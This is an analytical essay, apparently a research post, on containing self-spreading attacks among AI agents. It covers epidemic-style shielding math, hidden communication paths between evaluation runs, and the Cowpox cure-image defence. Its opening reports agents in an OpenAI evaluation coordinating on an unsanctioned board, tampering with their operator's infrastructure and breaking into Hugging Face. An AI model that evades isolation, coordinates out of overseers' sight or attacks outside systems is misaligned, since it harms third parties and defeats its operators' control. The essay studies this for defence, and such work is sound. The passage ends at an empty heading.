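In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. OpenAI later brought in two outside researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, who published their report as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

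This intrusion differed from the usual propagating attack, in which an outsider plants the first malicious content. Wu, Ying and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. But the agents passed plans for unauthorised actions to one another, so the defender faced similar questions about what it could see and stop.

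OpenAI had nearly complete control over the agents. It ran them and could stop them, cut their network connections or change their models. It also had detailed records. noze reports that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

Having records to read afterwards is different from watching events as they happen. Redwood Research, citing OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, notes that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. This does not establish when OpenAI's staff first noticed. Still, the company owned every agent involved, and agents were using such a board again in July. The isolation OpenAI intended was a poor guide to which agents were in contact.

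OpenAI also described a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued past 13 July, which was outside the investigation's scope. An owner stops, inspects and updates its agents through its own computers. If agents can tamper with those computers, the owner's rights are less secure than they look in an access profile.

Hugging Face controlled none of the agents. Like any company under attack, it could examine activity on its own systems, block connections and cancel stolen credentials, but it could not read the agents' reasoning or prevent them from trying another target. Its forensic team later reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from logs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

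The host of a message board has a third kind of access. The host can normally read every post, delete posts, block writers or close the board without controlling an agent. However, the host may not know who the writers are, and they can move elsewhere. The host might be the agents' owner or a stranger. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe a separate episode in which agents used a public wiki called DSEWiki as a board. Outside investigators went through its revision histories and found about 18,000 posts whose writers identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of the posts exchanged answers or ways around restrictions. An ordinary visitor to a public site may therefore see more of the agents' coordination than a defender who owns several of the agents but reads only their private memories.

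OpenAI controlled far more agents than Hugging Face or any outside host, and it was the only one of them that could stop the agents altogether. But Hugging Face was probably better placed to notice the break-in, because it happened on Hugging Face's machines. An outside host could also have disrupted coordination among many agents at once by closing one board.

The investigators could read agents' private reasoning, which neither Hugging Face nor an outside host could normally do, but they arrived after the attack and could not control the agents. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Investigators with this kind of access can explain an outbreak and help prevent the next one, but they cannot stop one in progress.

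### Paths that the operator did not intend

Other agents besides OpenAI's have had more ways to communicate than their operators intended. Wu, Ying and colleagues audited 14 deployment cases for evaluating agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. The agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated phones or used business software, among other tasks. Evaluators normally treat each run as separate, and the researchers examined whether information could still pass between runs. They traced default settings and published launch instructions, then ran five tests on their own machines.

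They confirmed one such path in mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. It runs each agent's commands in a container, an environment that the software Docker keeps separate from other programs. With the default settings, two containers joined the same network. They started a small service in one container and used the other to fetch three freshly generated strings from it. When they turned off networking for the receiving container, the transfer failed, though the container could still run commands locally.

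Other paths used shared storage. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, separate attempts at the same task shared a workspace, and the researchers showed that one attempt could overwrite another's files. In some web-browsing tests, different runs used the same application accounts, so one run might leave notes for another. The researchers list this second path as possible but unconfirmed, and the scheduling rules in those tests make it less likely to matter.

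Several set-ups kept runs apart. The evaluation tool Harbor gave each session its own network, and an attempt to read across sessions timed out. Templates in another tool, Inspect, turned networking off. Harbor and mini-SWE-agent both use Docker, so knowing that agents run in separate containers is not enough to tell whether they can communicate.

The audit cannot show how common such paths are, because the researchers chose the cases deliberately, not at random. In the mini-SWE-agent test, they supplied the network address themselves and used no AI model, so the test shows that the path was open but not that agents would find it. The July events are some evidence that agents do find such paths, although the audit did not cover OpenAI's private systems and cannot show how the agents there came to share a board.

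In the mini-SWE-agent case, an operator who owned both containers, and could read or change anything in them, might still have recorded in an access profile that the two agents had no contact. An operator who thinks to look can find this mistake easily. Wu, Ying and colleagues recommend writing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether another run can read it. They would also test runs that happen one after the other, since a saved file can connect two agents that are never active at the same time. A defender who controls only a few agents can't run this test on the others, so it has to guess at much of the contact network.

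## How many agents must be shielded, and which ones

A defender's most direct option is to shield the agents it controls, so that they neither catch the attack nor pass it on. Other agents benefit indirectly, because an infected agent's contacts with shielded agents don't spread the attack. If the defender shields enough agents, infected agents recover faster than they infect others, and the outbreak ends even among the unshielded agents.

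### Adding shielded agents to the spread equation

Let f be the share of agents that the defender shields. In the Agent Smith simulation, a carrier can now pass the malicious image only to an answerer that is both clean and unshielded. Shielded agents never carry the image, so the share of such agents is 1 − f − r, and the spread equation becomes:

dr/dt = βr(1 − f − r)/2 − γr

Taking r out as a common factor gives:

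dr/dt = r × [β(1 − f)/2 − γ − (β/2)r]

As before, the attack dies out if the bracket is negative for every positive r, which now requires β(1 − f)/2 to be no larger than γ. Rearranging gives the required coverage:

f = 1 − 2γ/β

With the default values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the defender has to shield 75% of agents, or 96 out of 128.

With less coverage, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β − f. Shielding 4 of 128 agents therefore lowers it from 75% to about 72%, or from 96 carriers to 92. On average, three of the four shielded agents would otherwise have been carrying the image, so the other 124 agents have only one fewer carrier among them. The attack also spreads almost as fast, with the number of carriers initially doubling every 2.4 rounds instead of every 2.3.

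The share of agents that must be shielded equals the share that would stay infected without protection, which is 75% here. At that level, three of every four agents a carrier meets already have the image, so the carrier infects only one new agent on average before it recovers. Meeting a shielded agent also causes no new infection. If 75% of agents are shielded from the start, even the first carrier therefore infects no more than one other agent on average.

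The match also holds in a more general model of evenly connected populations. *Immunization of complex networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, derives a required coverage of (λ − λc)/λ, where λ is the rate at which an infection crosses a connection divided by the rate of recovery, and λc is the value above which the infection can persist. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, also by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, gives the same expression for the lasting infection level. An analyst who has projected the lasting infection level in an unprotected population can therefore use that figure as the required coverage, as long as agents mix evenly and can catch the attack again after recovering.

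### Shields that only partly work

Real protections let some attacks through. Let e be the fraction by which a protection lowers an agent's chance of infection, so that e = 0.9 means it stops nine of every ten attempts that would have succeeded. Protecting a share f of agents then lowers the average chance of infection by a fraction ef, and the required coverage becomes:

f = (1 − 2γ/β)/e

With the default values, a 90% effective shield has to cover 83% of agents to end the outbreak, and a 75% effective one has to cover all of them. A shield that is less than 75% effective cannot end the outbreak even if every agent has it.

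This rule assumes that a protected agent spreads the attack normally once infected, but some protections also reduce spreading. If a shield halves both the chance of catching the attack and the chance of passing it on, only a quarter of the transmission through that agent remains, and e is effectively 0.75.

### Coverage for recent systems

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a self-copying attack on OpenClaw assistants and projects how it would spread among 40,000 of them, assuming that each assistant contacts five others per cycle of interaction. In tests, the attack succeeded between 40% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. The paper projects that the infected share will settle at 95–97% if owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean up half.

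By the coverage rule, a defender would also have to shield these shares. With rare clean-up, that means at least 38,000 of the 40,000 assistants. A defender with 3% of them, the share in most of the Cowpox tests, would lower the lasting level by only about three percentage points.

The 37–58% range is probably too low as a coverage target. With Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, one infected assistant infects two others per cycle, making three infected assistants, and clean-up reduces these to 1.5 on average. To stop the number from growing, the defender has to halve new infections, which takes 50% coverage. For Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant model, the same calculation gives 76%. The 37–58% range is lower because Zhang and colleagues convert growth per cycle into a continuous rate by taking a logarithm, which shrinks large growth rates more than small ones. Applying the coverage rule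 after this conversion understates the shielding needed.

They also tested security instructions that owners can add to an assistant's files. Across four models, the strongest set cut the attack's overall success from 65% to 37%, so e is about 0.43. If every owner added these instructions, an infected assistant would still infect about 1.85 others per cycle, and the attack would persist even if half of infections were cleared each cycle.

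Fewer agents could need shielding in practice, because the estimate assumes five contacts and the attack could try each target up to three times. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside their testbed. They project that with one contact per cycle and the average success rate, clearing half of infections would end the outbreak without shielding.

A simpler calculation shows how strongly the number of contacts affects the share of agents that must be shielded. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calculates R, the number of new infections that one infected agent causes, by multiplying the number of agents that read each message in a channel by the chance that a reader obeys a malicious message and passes it on. An outbreak needs R above 1, so the share that must be shielded is 1 − 1/R. In Agent Smith, R is β/2γ, or 4, which again gives 75%. The table applies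 this formula to published rates of successful prompt injection for three models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Model and injection success rate | 4 readers per message | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7%) | None needed | 7% | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (27.2%) | 8% | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%) | 16% | 66% | 83% |

Wang and Saxena treat these success rates as upper limits, since a model that obeys an injection may still fail to pass it on. Even so, for the most resistant model, increasing the number of agents reading each message from 10 to 20 raises the share that must be shielded from 7% to 53%. A defender who can limit how many agents read a message may gain more from doing so than from shielding a few agents.

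### Protection that only blocks outgoing attacks

Some protections, such as a filter on outgoing messages, stop an agent from spreading an attack but not from catching one. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, call this local containment and calculate how much it would slow an internet worm. If a share α of vulnerable machines have perfect containment, the worm spreads 1/(1 − α) times more slowly. Containment on half the machines therefore slows it only twofold, and on 90% tenfold, because the remaining machines keep attacking at full speed.

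The value of a twofold delay depends on how fast the worm spreads. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in 2001, so halving its speed would have given defenders about fourteen more hours. Slammer infected about 100,000 machines within ten minutes, so halving its speed would have given them about ten more minutes.

Owners also have little reason to install local containment. In simulations by Brumley and colleagues, machines with it caught the worm as often as machines without it. In a simulated Code Red outbreak, by contrast, two protections against incoming attacks kept nearly all participating machines clean during the period measured, whether 25% or 75% of machines took part, while every other machine caught the worm.

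Machines in these simulations never recover, which makes partial coverage look worse than it would in a system like Agent Smith. There, containment on half the agents would cut early growth by two-thirds, from 30% to 10% per round, because recovery would still remove carriers at the same rate. Either containment or full shielding would end the outbreak at 75% coverage. Below that level, full shielding leaves fewer carriers. At 50% coverage, it leaves a quarter of all agents carrying the image, compared with half under containment.

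When agents do not recover, γ is zero and the coverage rule requires shielding 100% of them. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* came close to this, since they hardly ever lost an infection. Shielding only some agents in such a system protects those agents and delays the attack, but it still spreads among the rest.

### Networks with hubs

So far, we have assumed that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Data on early computer viruses suggest that this is often wrong. Between 1996 and 2000, viruses typically survived for 6 to 14 months while infecting perhaps one computer in a thousand, or fewer. With even mixing, an infection can stay that rare for so long only if its spreading rate is just above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought it implausible that every virus had such a rate. They argued that viruses persisted because some computers had far more connections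 than others.

A hub is an agent with many more links than most, where a link is a connection along which an attack can pass. Hubs matter for two reasons, since they have more chances to catch an attack and more chances to spread it. The number of links k therefore enters the formula for random shielding as a square:

1 − f = ⟨k⟩/(λ⟨k²⟩)

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per agent and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared numbers.

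If 1,000 agents have 4 links each and λ is 0.25, then ⟨k⟩ is 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 16, and f is zero, so the attack dies out without any shielding. If instead 900 agents have 2 links and 100 hubs have 22, the average is still 4, but ⟨k²⟩ rises to 52, and a defender who picks agents at random has to shield 69% of them.

Far fewer agents need shielding under targeted immunisation, which starts with those that have the most links. In this example, the outbreak ends when ⟨k²⟩ falls from 52 to 16, counting each shielded agent as zero. One hub contributes as much to ⟨k²⟩ as 121 ordinary agents, so shielding about 75 hubs, or 7.5% of the population, is enough.

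Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested both methods in simulated networks of 10,000 to a million nodes, with an average of six links per node and λ = 0.25. In a network without large hubs, random shielding ended the outbreak when about 38.5% of nodes were shielded, close to the theoretical value of 36%. Choosing the best-connected nodes instead made no difference.

They also tested a network with hubs, which they built by adding nodes one at a time. Each new node forms m links and prefers nodes that already have many. As such a network grows without limit, the random coverage required approaches 100%. It does so slowly, however, and their formulas for finite networks give roughly 71% for 10,000 nodes and 81% for a million. For targeted shielding, they derive:

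f ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

With m = 3, the formula gives about 7%, less than half of the roughly 16% needed in their simulations. The formula is an approximation for very large networks in which the defender shields only a tiny share of nodes.

The pattern also held on a map of part of the internet, with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links. Shielding a random quarter of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half, but shielding a very small number of the best-connected nodes prevented lasting outbreaks.

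A defender can leave some large hubs unshielded. Under what Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani call proportional immunisation, the share of agents shielded rises with their number of links. At λ = 0.25, the defender shields none of the agents with four links or fewer, half of those with eight and 90% of those with forty. By their formula, this requires shielding about 19% of agents in the same model network, although they did not simulate it.

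### Finding hubs without a map

Targeted immunisation requires the defender to know how many links each agent has. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that this information makes targeting very effective, but that targeting is hard to use in practice because people know only part of the network.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham propose a way around this, called acquaintance immunisation, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. The defender picks agents at random, asks each for one randomly chosen contact, and shields the contacts. An agent with 22 links has 22 contacts who might name it, so it is much more likely to be named than an agent with two links. Lee and Jo (2026) trace this to the principle that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do, in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*. An agent at the end of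 a random link has, on average, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links, which is 13 in the example with 1,000 agents, compared with 4 for an agent picked at random.

To work out the coverage, let p be the number of questions the defender asks divided by the number of agents. Each time the defender asks a contact with j links, it names a given neighbour with probability 1/j, so the chance that it never names that neighbour is about e^(−p/j), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Let ν be the average of this chance over an agent's possible contacts. An agent with k links remains unshielded if none of its contacts names it, which has probability ν^k and quickly becomes less likely as k rises.

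In the example, with 250 questions, p is 0.25 and ν is about 0.94. The defender then shields around 74% of the hubs but 11% of the ordinary agents, which is roughly enough to end the outbreak.

| Method | What the defender must find out | Agents to shield, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the network | About 690 |
| Acquaintance | One contact for each of 250 random agents | About 180 |
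| Targeted | Which agents have the most links | About 75 |

Cohen and colleagues calculate that acquaintance immunisation can stop an infection with about 25% coverage in networks with hubs, where random immunisation would need nearly 100%. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) puts the figure at 20–25% and reports another method that uses only local information and works nearly as well as targeting the hubs. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) reports that acquaintance immunisation also needs lower coverage than random immunisation in networks where connections are spread fairly evenly.

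Another option is to follow a random path through the network and shield every agent along the way, which *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes as equally effective. For AI agents, a security team could follow file exchanges from one assistant to the next. Both methods only help the defender find the right agents. The defender still needs permission to change them, and an owner who is a stranger may well refuse.

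The answers could also be dishonest. Cohen and colleagues expect less manipulation than if people were asked how many contacts they have, because each person reports on somebody else. They suggest sometimes ignoring a named contact and sometimes shielding an agent at random. These precautions might not be enough against an attacker who already controls many agents and can have them name one another.

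### A star network by hand

Choosing the right agents to shield helps most in a star network, where one central agent is linked to every other agent and the others aren't linked to each other. For example, a company might have a coordinating agent pass work to ten specialist agents and collect the results. Suppose an attack starts at an unshielded specialist and always crosses a link, and agents never recover.

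Without shielding, the attack spreads from the first specialist to the coordinator and then to everyone else, infecting all 11 agents. Shielding one specialist reduces the number of infected agents to 10, and shielding five specialists (45% of the system) reduces it to six. Shielding only the coordinator (9% of the system) keeps the attack from spreading beyond the first specialist.

A defender who can shield one agent but doesn't know which is the coordinator has a 1 in 11 chance of picking it at random. The expected number of infections is then (1 × 1 + 10 × 10)/11, or about 9.2. The defender can do better by asking a random agent for a contact and shielding that contact. In 10 cases out of 11, the agent asked is a specialist, whose only contact is the coordinator, so the expected number falls to (10 × 1 + 1 × 10)/11, or about 1.8.

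Shielding 4 of the 128 agents in the Cowpox tests would be enough on its own to stop an attack from spreading only if nearly all content passed through those 4. Some company systems may route content this way, but a large population of personal assistants probably does not.

A hub can also be something other than an agent. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most of the infections came from one document. A defender with permission to edit that document could have removed the malicious text without controlling any assistant.

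### Network shape among language models

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of network position by simulating agents that meet in pairs and try to choose the same word from two options. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate 10,000 agents without running a model at every meeting, the researchers used recorded probabilities of how four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, choose a word given each possible memory.

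The population started in agreement on one word. The researchers then replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other word, and measured the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the agreement in at least half of 200 runs. They tested 11 pairs of words, starting from each word in turn.

| Where the committed agents sat | Median share needed, network with large hubs | Median share needed, nearly even network |
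|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

Breaking the agreement never required more committed agents in the best-connected positions than in random ones, or more in random positions than in the least-connected ones. But the required share of committed agents varied widely. In the network with large hubs, the mean share for the best-connected positions was 9%, three times the median. In seven cases with committed agents in the least-connected positions, the agreement broke only when every agent in the population was committed.

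Tests with even mixing also tended to make populations look safer than they were. With Phi-4 and its preferred word, for example, randomly placed committed agents had to make up 29% of an evenly mixed population but only 13% of a network where each agent had four links. The pattern was reversed for Llama and its preferred word, so a test with even mixing doesn't give a reliable upper or lower bound on the share needed.

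These results support protecting hubs first, since an attacker who controls them needs few agents. They do not show how many hubs a defender must shield, because a committed agent argues for its word at every meeting, while a shielded agent only does not catch or pass on an attack. Choosing between two words is also much simpler than following malicious instructions.

The study helps explain why hubs are powerful. In a related test, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the agents' partners before each meeting but kept each agent's number of links. Once most meetings were succeeding, hubs still reached agreement ahead of other agents by about the same margin, so their lead came from taking part in more meetings. An agent with a thousand contacts that exchanges one file a day may therefore matter less than an agent with ten contacts that exchanges hundreds. In the Agent Smith simulation, every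 agent has exactly one chat per round, so there are no hubs to target.

### When the defender cannot shield the right agents

The best agents to shield may belong to someone else. In the example with 1,000 agents, suppose the defender owns all 900 ordinary agents and none of the hubs. Shielding all 900 lowers ⟨k²⟩ only from 52 to 48.4, still three times the level at which the outbreak ends, so the attack would persist among the hubs even with 90% of agents shielded. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same problem with the internet. They concluded that protecting it properly would take a global organisation able to secure selected high-traffic routers and domains, but they could not see how one would operate on a network that nobody runs as a whole.

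Misidentifying some hubs hurts a defender less than not owning them. If half of the agents that a defender takes for hubs turn out to be ordinary, it has to shield about 150 agents in the example instead of 75, still far fewer than the 690 needed if it chose at random. Past traffic may be a poor guide to which agents are hubs, though. *Share-Borne AI Virus* could identify the assistants that caused most transmissions only afterwards, and some of them may have spread the attack widely just because a popular document passed through them.

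Unlike a disease, an attacker can choose its targets. Brumley and colleagues consider worms that carry a list of vulnerable machines and attack only those. If infected agents could recognise shielded agents and avoid them, shielding an agent would no longer protect any others. With the default values for Agent Smith, three quarters of the unshielded agents would carry the image regardless of how many agents the defender shielded. Shielding 75% of agents, which ends the outbreak under random pairing, would still leave about 19% of all agents as carriers.

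An attacker can also look for routes around a shielded hub. If the ten specialists in the star share a folder that the coordinator never touches, an attack can spread through that folder to all ten. As with the mini-SWE-agent containers, the operator may not know the route exists.

Repeated attempts may get through an imperfect shield. A shield that stops 90% of attempts has a 35% chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts, and a hub receives more attempts than other agents. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a protected machine count each sender's failed attempts and refuse further connections from that sender after a set number. A shielded agent could do the same with messages if it can recognise a failed attack and the attacker cannot easily switch to a new sender.

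## A cure that spreads from a few agents

Shielding 4 of 128 agents leaves the other 124 almost as exposed as before. Cowpox, the defence that Wu and colleagues built for the Agent Smith simulation, has those four agents release a harmless image that displaces the malicious one.

### How a defended agent makes and releases the cure

A defended agent chats like any other agent. When an infected questioner sends it the malicious image, it saves the image to its album and writes an answer. An inspector model then judges whether the answer is harmful. The inspector's prompt varies at random so that an attacker can't tailor an output to get past one fixed wording. If the inspector flags the answer, the agent finds the image that led to it, makes a cure image, and replaces the malicious image with the cure.

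The next time the defended agent is a questioner, it will probably retrieve the cure and send it to its partner, and the partner will save it in its album. If the album already contains the malicious image, retrieval picks the cure because it scores slightly higher, so from then on the partner sends the cure instead. The malicious image stays in the album, unused, until newer pictures push it out.

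Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one simulated agent, Mary. Mary received the malicious image in round 3, passed it on in round 4, and stayed infected until another agent sent Mary the cure in round 25. Mary passed on the cure in round 26.

The two ways to make the cure both change an image's pixels step by step to raise its retrieval score. They use the kind of plan an agent writes when its chat history contains the malicious content.

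The first strategy starts from the malicious image, which suits cases where that image also holds useful information. The full procedure raises the image's retrieval score and pushes the model's answer away from the harmful one. The second step was usually unnecessary, because raising the retrieval score for long enough also removed the image's harmful effect. A test on 200 images used BLEU, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare the model's answers with its answers about the original harmless pictures. Answers about the cures scored 0.82 to 0.87, while answers about the malicious versions scored 0.01 or less.

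The second strategy starts from a harmless image the defended agent has seen before and raises its score until it exceeds the malicious image's score. It also keeps the score high for the harmless image's own caption, so that agents still retrieve the image when it is relevant. The defended agent must therefore keep a stock of harmless images.

Wu and colleagues consider the first strategy usually stronger, but the difference is small. The first strategy brought the share of agents currently infected below 10% one or two rounds sooner, and the number of agents ever infected by round 32 differed by one.

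### The condition for recovery

The spread equation needs a third group once a cure is circulating. Let r be the infected share, c the cured share, and 1 − r − c the clean share. Four probabilities describe what happens in a chat:

- β: an infected questioner infects a clean answerer;
- δ (delta): a cured questioner passes the cure to a clean answerer;
- ε (epsilon): a cured questioner cures an infected answerer;
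- η (eta): an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer.

Counting pairs as before gives the changes per round:

change in r = ½ × [βr(1 − r − c) − (ε − η)rc]

change in c = ½ × [δc(1 − r − c) + (ε − η)rc]

Wu and colleagues prove that the infected share goes to zero if ε is greater than η. They assume that agents never forget (γ = 0) and that the cure enters clean agents as easily as infected ones (δ = ε). The second equation then becomes:

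change in c = ½c × [ε(1 − c) − ηr]

Since r cannot exceed 1 − c, the bracket is positive whenever ε is greater than η and some agents remain uncured, so the cured share keeps rising until it reaches 100%. The researchers treat ε > η as equivalent to the cure having the higher average retrieval score. This is reasonable, because curing an infected agent and reinfecting a cured one both put the two images in the same album, where the image with the higher score is retrieved.

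The proof also replaces chance with averages and holds the probabilities constant, which probably matters little in a large population. The assumption that agents never forget matters more, since the simulated agents keep only three chats and ten images. If β is 0.8, δ and ε are 0.4, η is 0.1, and agents lose either image at a rate of 0.1 per round, the cure spreading alone would level off at half of the agents. If a few agents were then infected, their number would grow by 2.5% per round, so the attack would persist even though ε is four times η.

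In simulations with smaller albums, fewer agents were infected at the peak, but more were infected at least once, because agents that lost the cure could catch the attack again. Longer chat histories also lowered the peak. Retrieving the cure depends on traces of the malicious content in an agent's history, so an agent with a longer history spreads the cure for longer.

Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the final outcome, and infections can rise first. With β, δ and ε all at 0.8 and η at 0.2, a system that is 50% infected and 10% cured will be 56.5% infected one round later. Infections keep growing until β(1 − r − c) equals (ε − η)c. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *Encounter-based worms*, derived the same kind of condition for a beneficial worm that chases a malicious one between mobile phones. If both worms always succeed, the number of phones with the malicious worm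 stops growing only once the beneficial worm is on as many phones as are still vulnerable.

### Results with four defended agents

The main experiments had 128 agents, 4 of them defended, and ran for 64 rounds. The attacker either altered a border around the image or changed every pixel slightly. The table gives results for the border attack.

| Attack | Ever infected by round 32, without and with cure | Peak currently infected, without and with cure | Currently infected at round 50, without and with cure |
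|---|---|---|---|
| Border of 6 pixels | 100%, 91% | 99%, 74% | 94%, 3% |
| Border of 8 pixels | 100%, 91% | 99%, 76% | 99%, 2% |
| Whole image, smaller changes | 94%, 84% | 99%, 55% | 97%, 3% |
| Whole image, larger changes | 100%, 90% | 100%, 69% | 94%, 2% |

Recovery was nearly complete. The share of agents currently infected fell below 10% between rounds 35 and 39, and GPT-4o's scores for the agents' answers to ordinary requests returned to their earlier level. Some of the early figures are wrong, because in three of the twelve reported rows the share currently infected at round 16 is higher than the share ever infected, which is impossible. The later figures don't have this problem.

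The cure prevented far fewer infections than it reversed. In the first row, about 116 of 128 agents had been infected by round 32, so the cure had spared about a dozen. Whether this counts as success depends on what an infected agent does. If it only writes offensive sentences, the harm largely stops when the agent recovers. If it emails a client's files to the attacker or deletes the only copy of a record, one round of infection may be enough to cause harm that a later cure can't undo.

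Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy use three separate measures: the number of devices ever infected, the peak number infected at once, and the total time devices spend infected, which they treat as the total damage. Cowpox does well on total time, moderately well on the peak, and only slightly better than no defence on the number ever infected.

In other runs, raising the number of defended agents to 16 lowered the outbreak's peak to nearly 40% and made it come sooner. Starting with up to 16 infected agents instead of one made the outbreak happen earlier but hardly changed its peak. When the system grew from 128 to 512 agents and the number of defended agents stayed at four, the peak came later and was higher, and the cure protected a smaller share of the agents.

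In a test with mixed agents, the malicious image spread less well, but the cure was almost as effective as before. The malicious image has to work on both the retrieval encoder and the model that writes the answers, while the cure mainly has to work on the encoder.

### The delay before the cure exists

No cure can exist until the attack reaches a defended agent. To estimate how far it will have spread by then, list all the agents in the order in which the attack would reach them, and suppose that every order is equally likely. Let κ (kappa) be the number of defended agents. They divide the undefended agents in the list into κ + 1 groups, the first of which comes before any defended agent. Each undefended agent is equally likely to be in any group, so on average the first group contains this share of them:

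1/(κ + 1)

With four defended agents, the attack reaches an average of 20% of the others before the cure does. This share is the same for a system of any size, so the number of victims grows with the system, from about 25 agents out of 128 to about 200,000 out of a million. Lowering the share to 5% takes 19 defended agents, and lowering it to 1% takes 99.

Luck makes a large difference when κ is small. The chance that the attack reaches more than a share x of the undefended agents first is about (1 − x)^κ. With four defended agents, the attack has an even chance of reaching more than 16% first and a 13% chance of reaching more than 40%.

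Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, reach a similar result by a different method. They calculate that a network operator must monitor about 7,500 of 85,000 vulnerable computers to detect a worm when roughly 11 are infected. The rule above gives the same number of infections, since 85,000 divided by 7,501 is about 11.

After detection, a defended agent can release the cure only once it is a questioner, which happens in half of the rounds, so it waits two rounds on average. In that time, the share of carriers would grow from 20% to about 29%, according to the spread equation with its default values. In the simulation, a defended agent can finish making its cure within the chat round. If this took longer, the attack would spread further.

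### Why the cure starts behind

When the first cure appears, one agent has it and perhaps a fifth of the system has the attack. The equations for r and c give a rough idea of what follows. Suppose that the cure passes between agents as easily as the malicious image, that cured agents never relapse, and that nobody forgets either image. Starting from the expected infected share and a single cured agent, the infected share peaks as follows:

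| Agents | Defended agents | Infected when the first cure appears | Peak infected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 20% | 70% |
| 128 | 16 | 6% | 50% |
| 512 | 4 | 20% | 84% |
| 1 million | 4 | 20% | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 31,250 | 32 agents | 70% |

The estimates for 128 agents are close to what Wu and colleagues observed, which was 55–76% with four defended agents in the runs above and nearly 40% with 16. The estimates are probably a little high when many agents are defended, because they count only the first defended agent as a source of the cure.

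The table suggests that four agents could eventually cure a system of a million, but only after almost every agent had been infected. To do as well as in the small simulation, the defender would need about 3% of the million, or 31,250 agents. That is hard to call "a very small number", and the threat model does not include a way for the defender to get them.

A faster cure would greatly reduce the peak number of infections. Shakkottai and Srikant studied a security patch that computers pass to one another, and simulated it against a worm like Code Red among 360,000 machines. At the start, 25 machines were infected and 10 had the patch. When the patch spread as fast as the worm, infections peaked at about 110,000. When it spread twice as fast, the peak was about 1,800. In general, the peak remains a fixed share of the system unless the patch spreads faster than the worm.

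Cowpox can't gain much speed this way, because the cure and the attack travel through the same chats and each agent has one chat per round. With β at 0.8, even a cure that passed in every chat would spread only 1.25 times as fast as the attack. Slowing the attack would have the same effect as speeding up the cure, but the defender would need a way to delay malicious messages without delaying the cure.

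### Missed detections and avoided agents

The inspector is fairly weak. In a test on single answers, the harmful answers it missed made up 12.5% of all answers. Wu and colleagues do not report how many answers were harmful, but if half were, the inspector missed a quarter of those. When it judged three turns and raised an alarm if any looked harmful, misses fell to 3.0% of all cases, but false alarms rose from 2.8% to 7.9%.

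Occasional misses delay detection only modestly. If each of four defended agents had one chance to recognise the attack and a 25% risk of missing it, the attack would reach about 27% of agents before the first detection, up from 20% with no misses. In practice, defended agents get more chances because infected agents keep sending them the image.

Repeated chances to catch an attack do not help if the inspector misses it for the same reason every time. The harmful answers in the test came from AdvBench, a collection of openly malicious requests and responses. But an attack that plants a false preference for Coca-Cola, like one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, produces answers that look harmless. If the inspector accepts all of them, the defended agents never make a cure.

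Infected agents may also contact defended agents less often than others, by chance or because the attacker has worked out which they are. If they reach a defended agent w times as often as an undefended one, the expected share reached first becomes:

1/(1 + κw)

With four defended agents, halving the contact rate (w = 0.5) raises the share from 20% to 33%, and cutting the rate to a tenth raises the share to 71%. If the attacker avoids all four, they never receive the image. A shielded agent that an attacker avoids still stays clean, but a defended agent waiting for a sample helps no one. This cannot happen in the simulation, because partners are random. A real defender might still get the image from a victim who reports it.

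By the same formula, the defender detects an attack earlier if its agents receive more content than most. Four agents that each meet the attack ten times as often as the average agent would detect it after it had reached about 2% of the others. The defender's agents also have to spread the cure. An assistant that reads everyone's documents will find the attack early, but it may not be the best one to spread the cure, which is easier for an assistant whose documents everyone reads.

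In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three assistants that spread the attack most were each the most widely read in their run, but more than half of the infected assistants passed it to nobody. If defended assistants were equally likely to pass a cure to nobody, there would be about an 8% chance that four chosen at random would all fail to spread it. This estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because assistants infected late in a run had few uninfected ones left to infect.

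### Whether every attack has a cure

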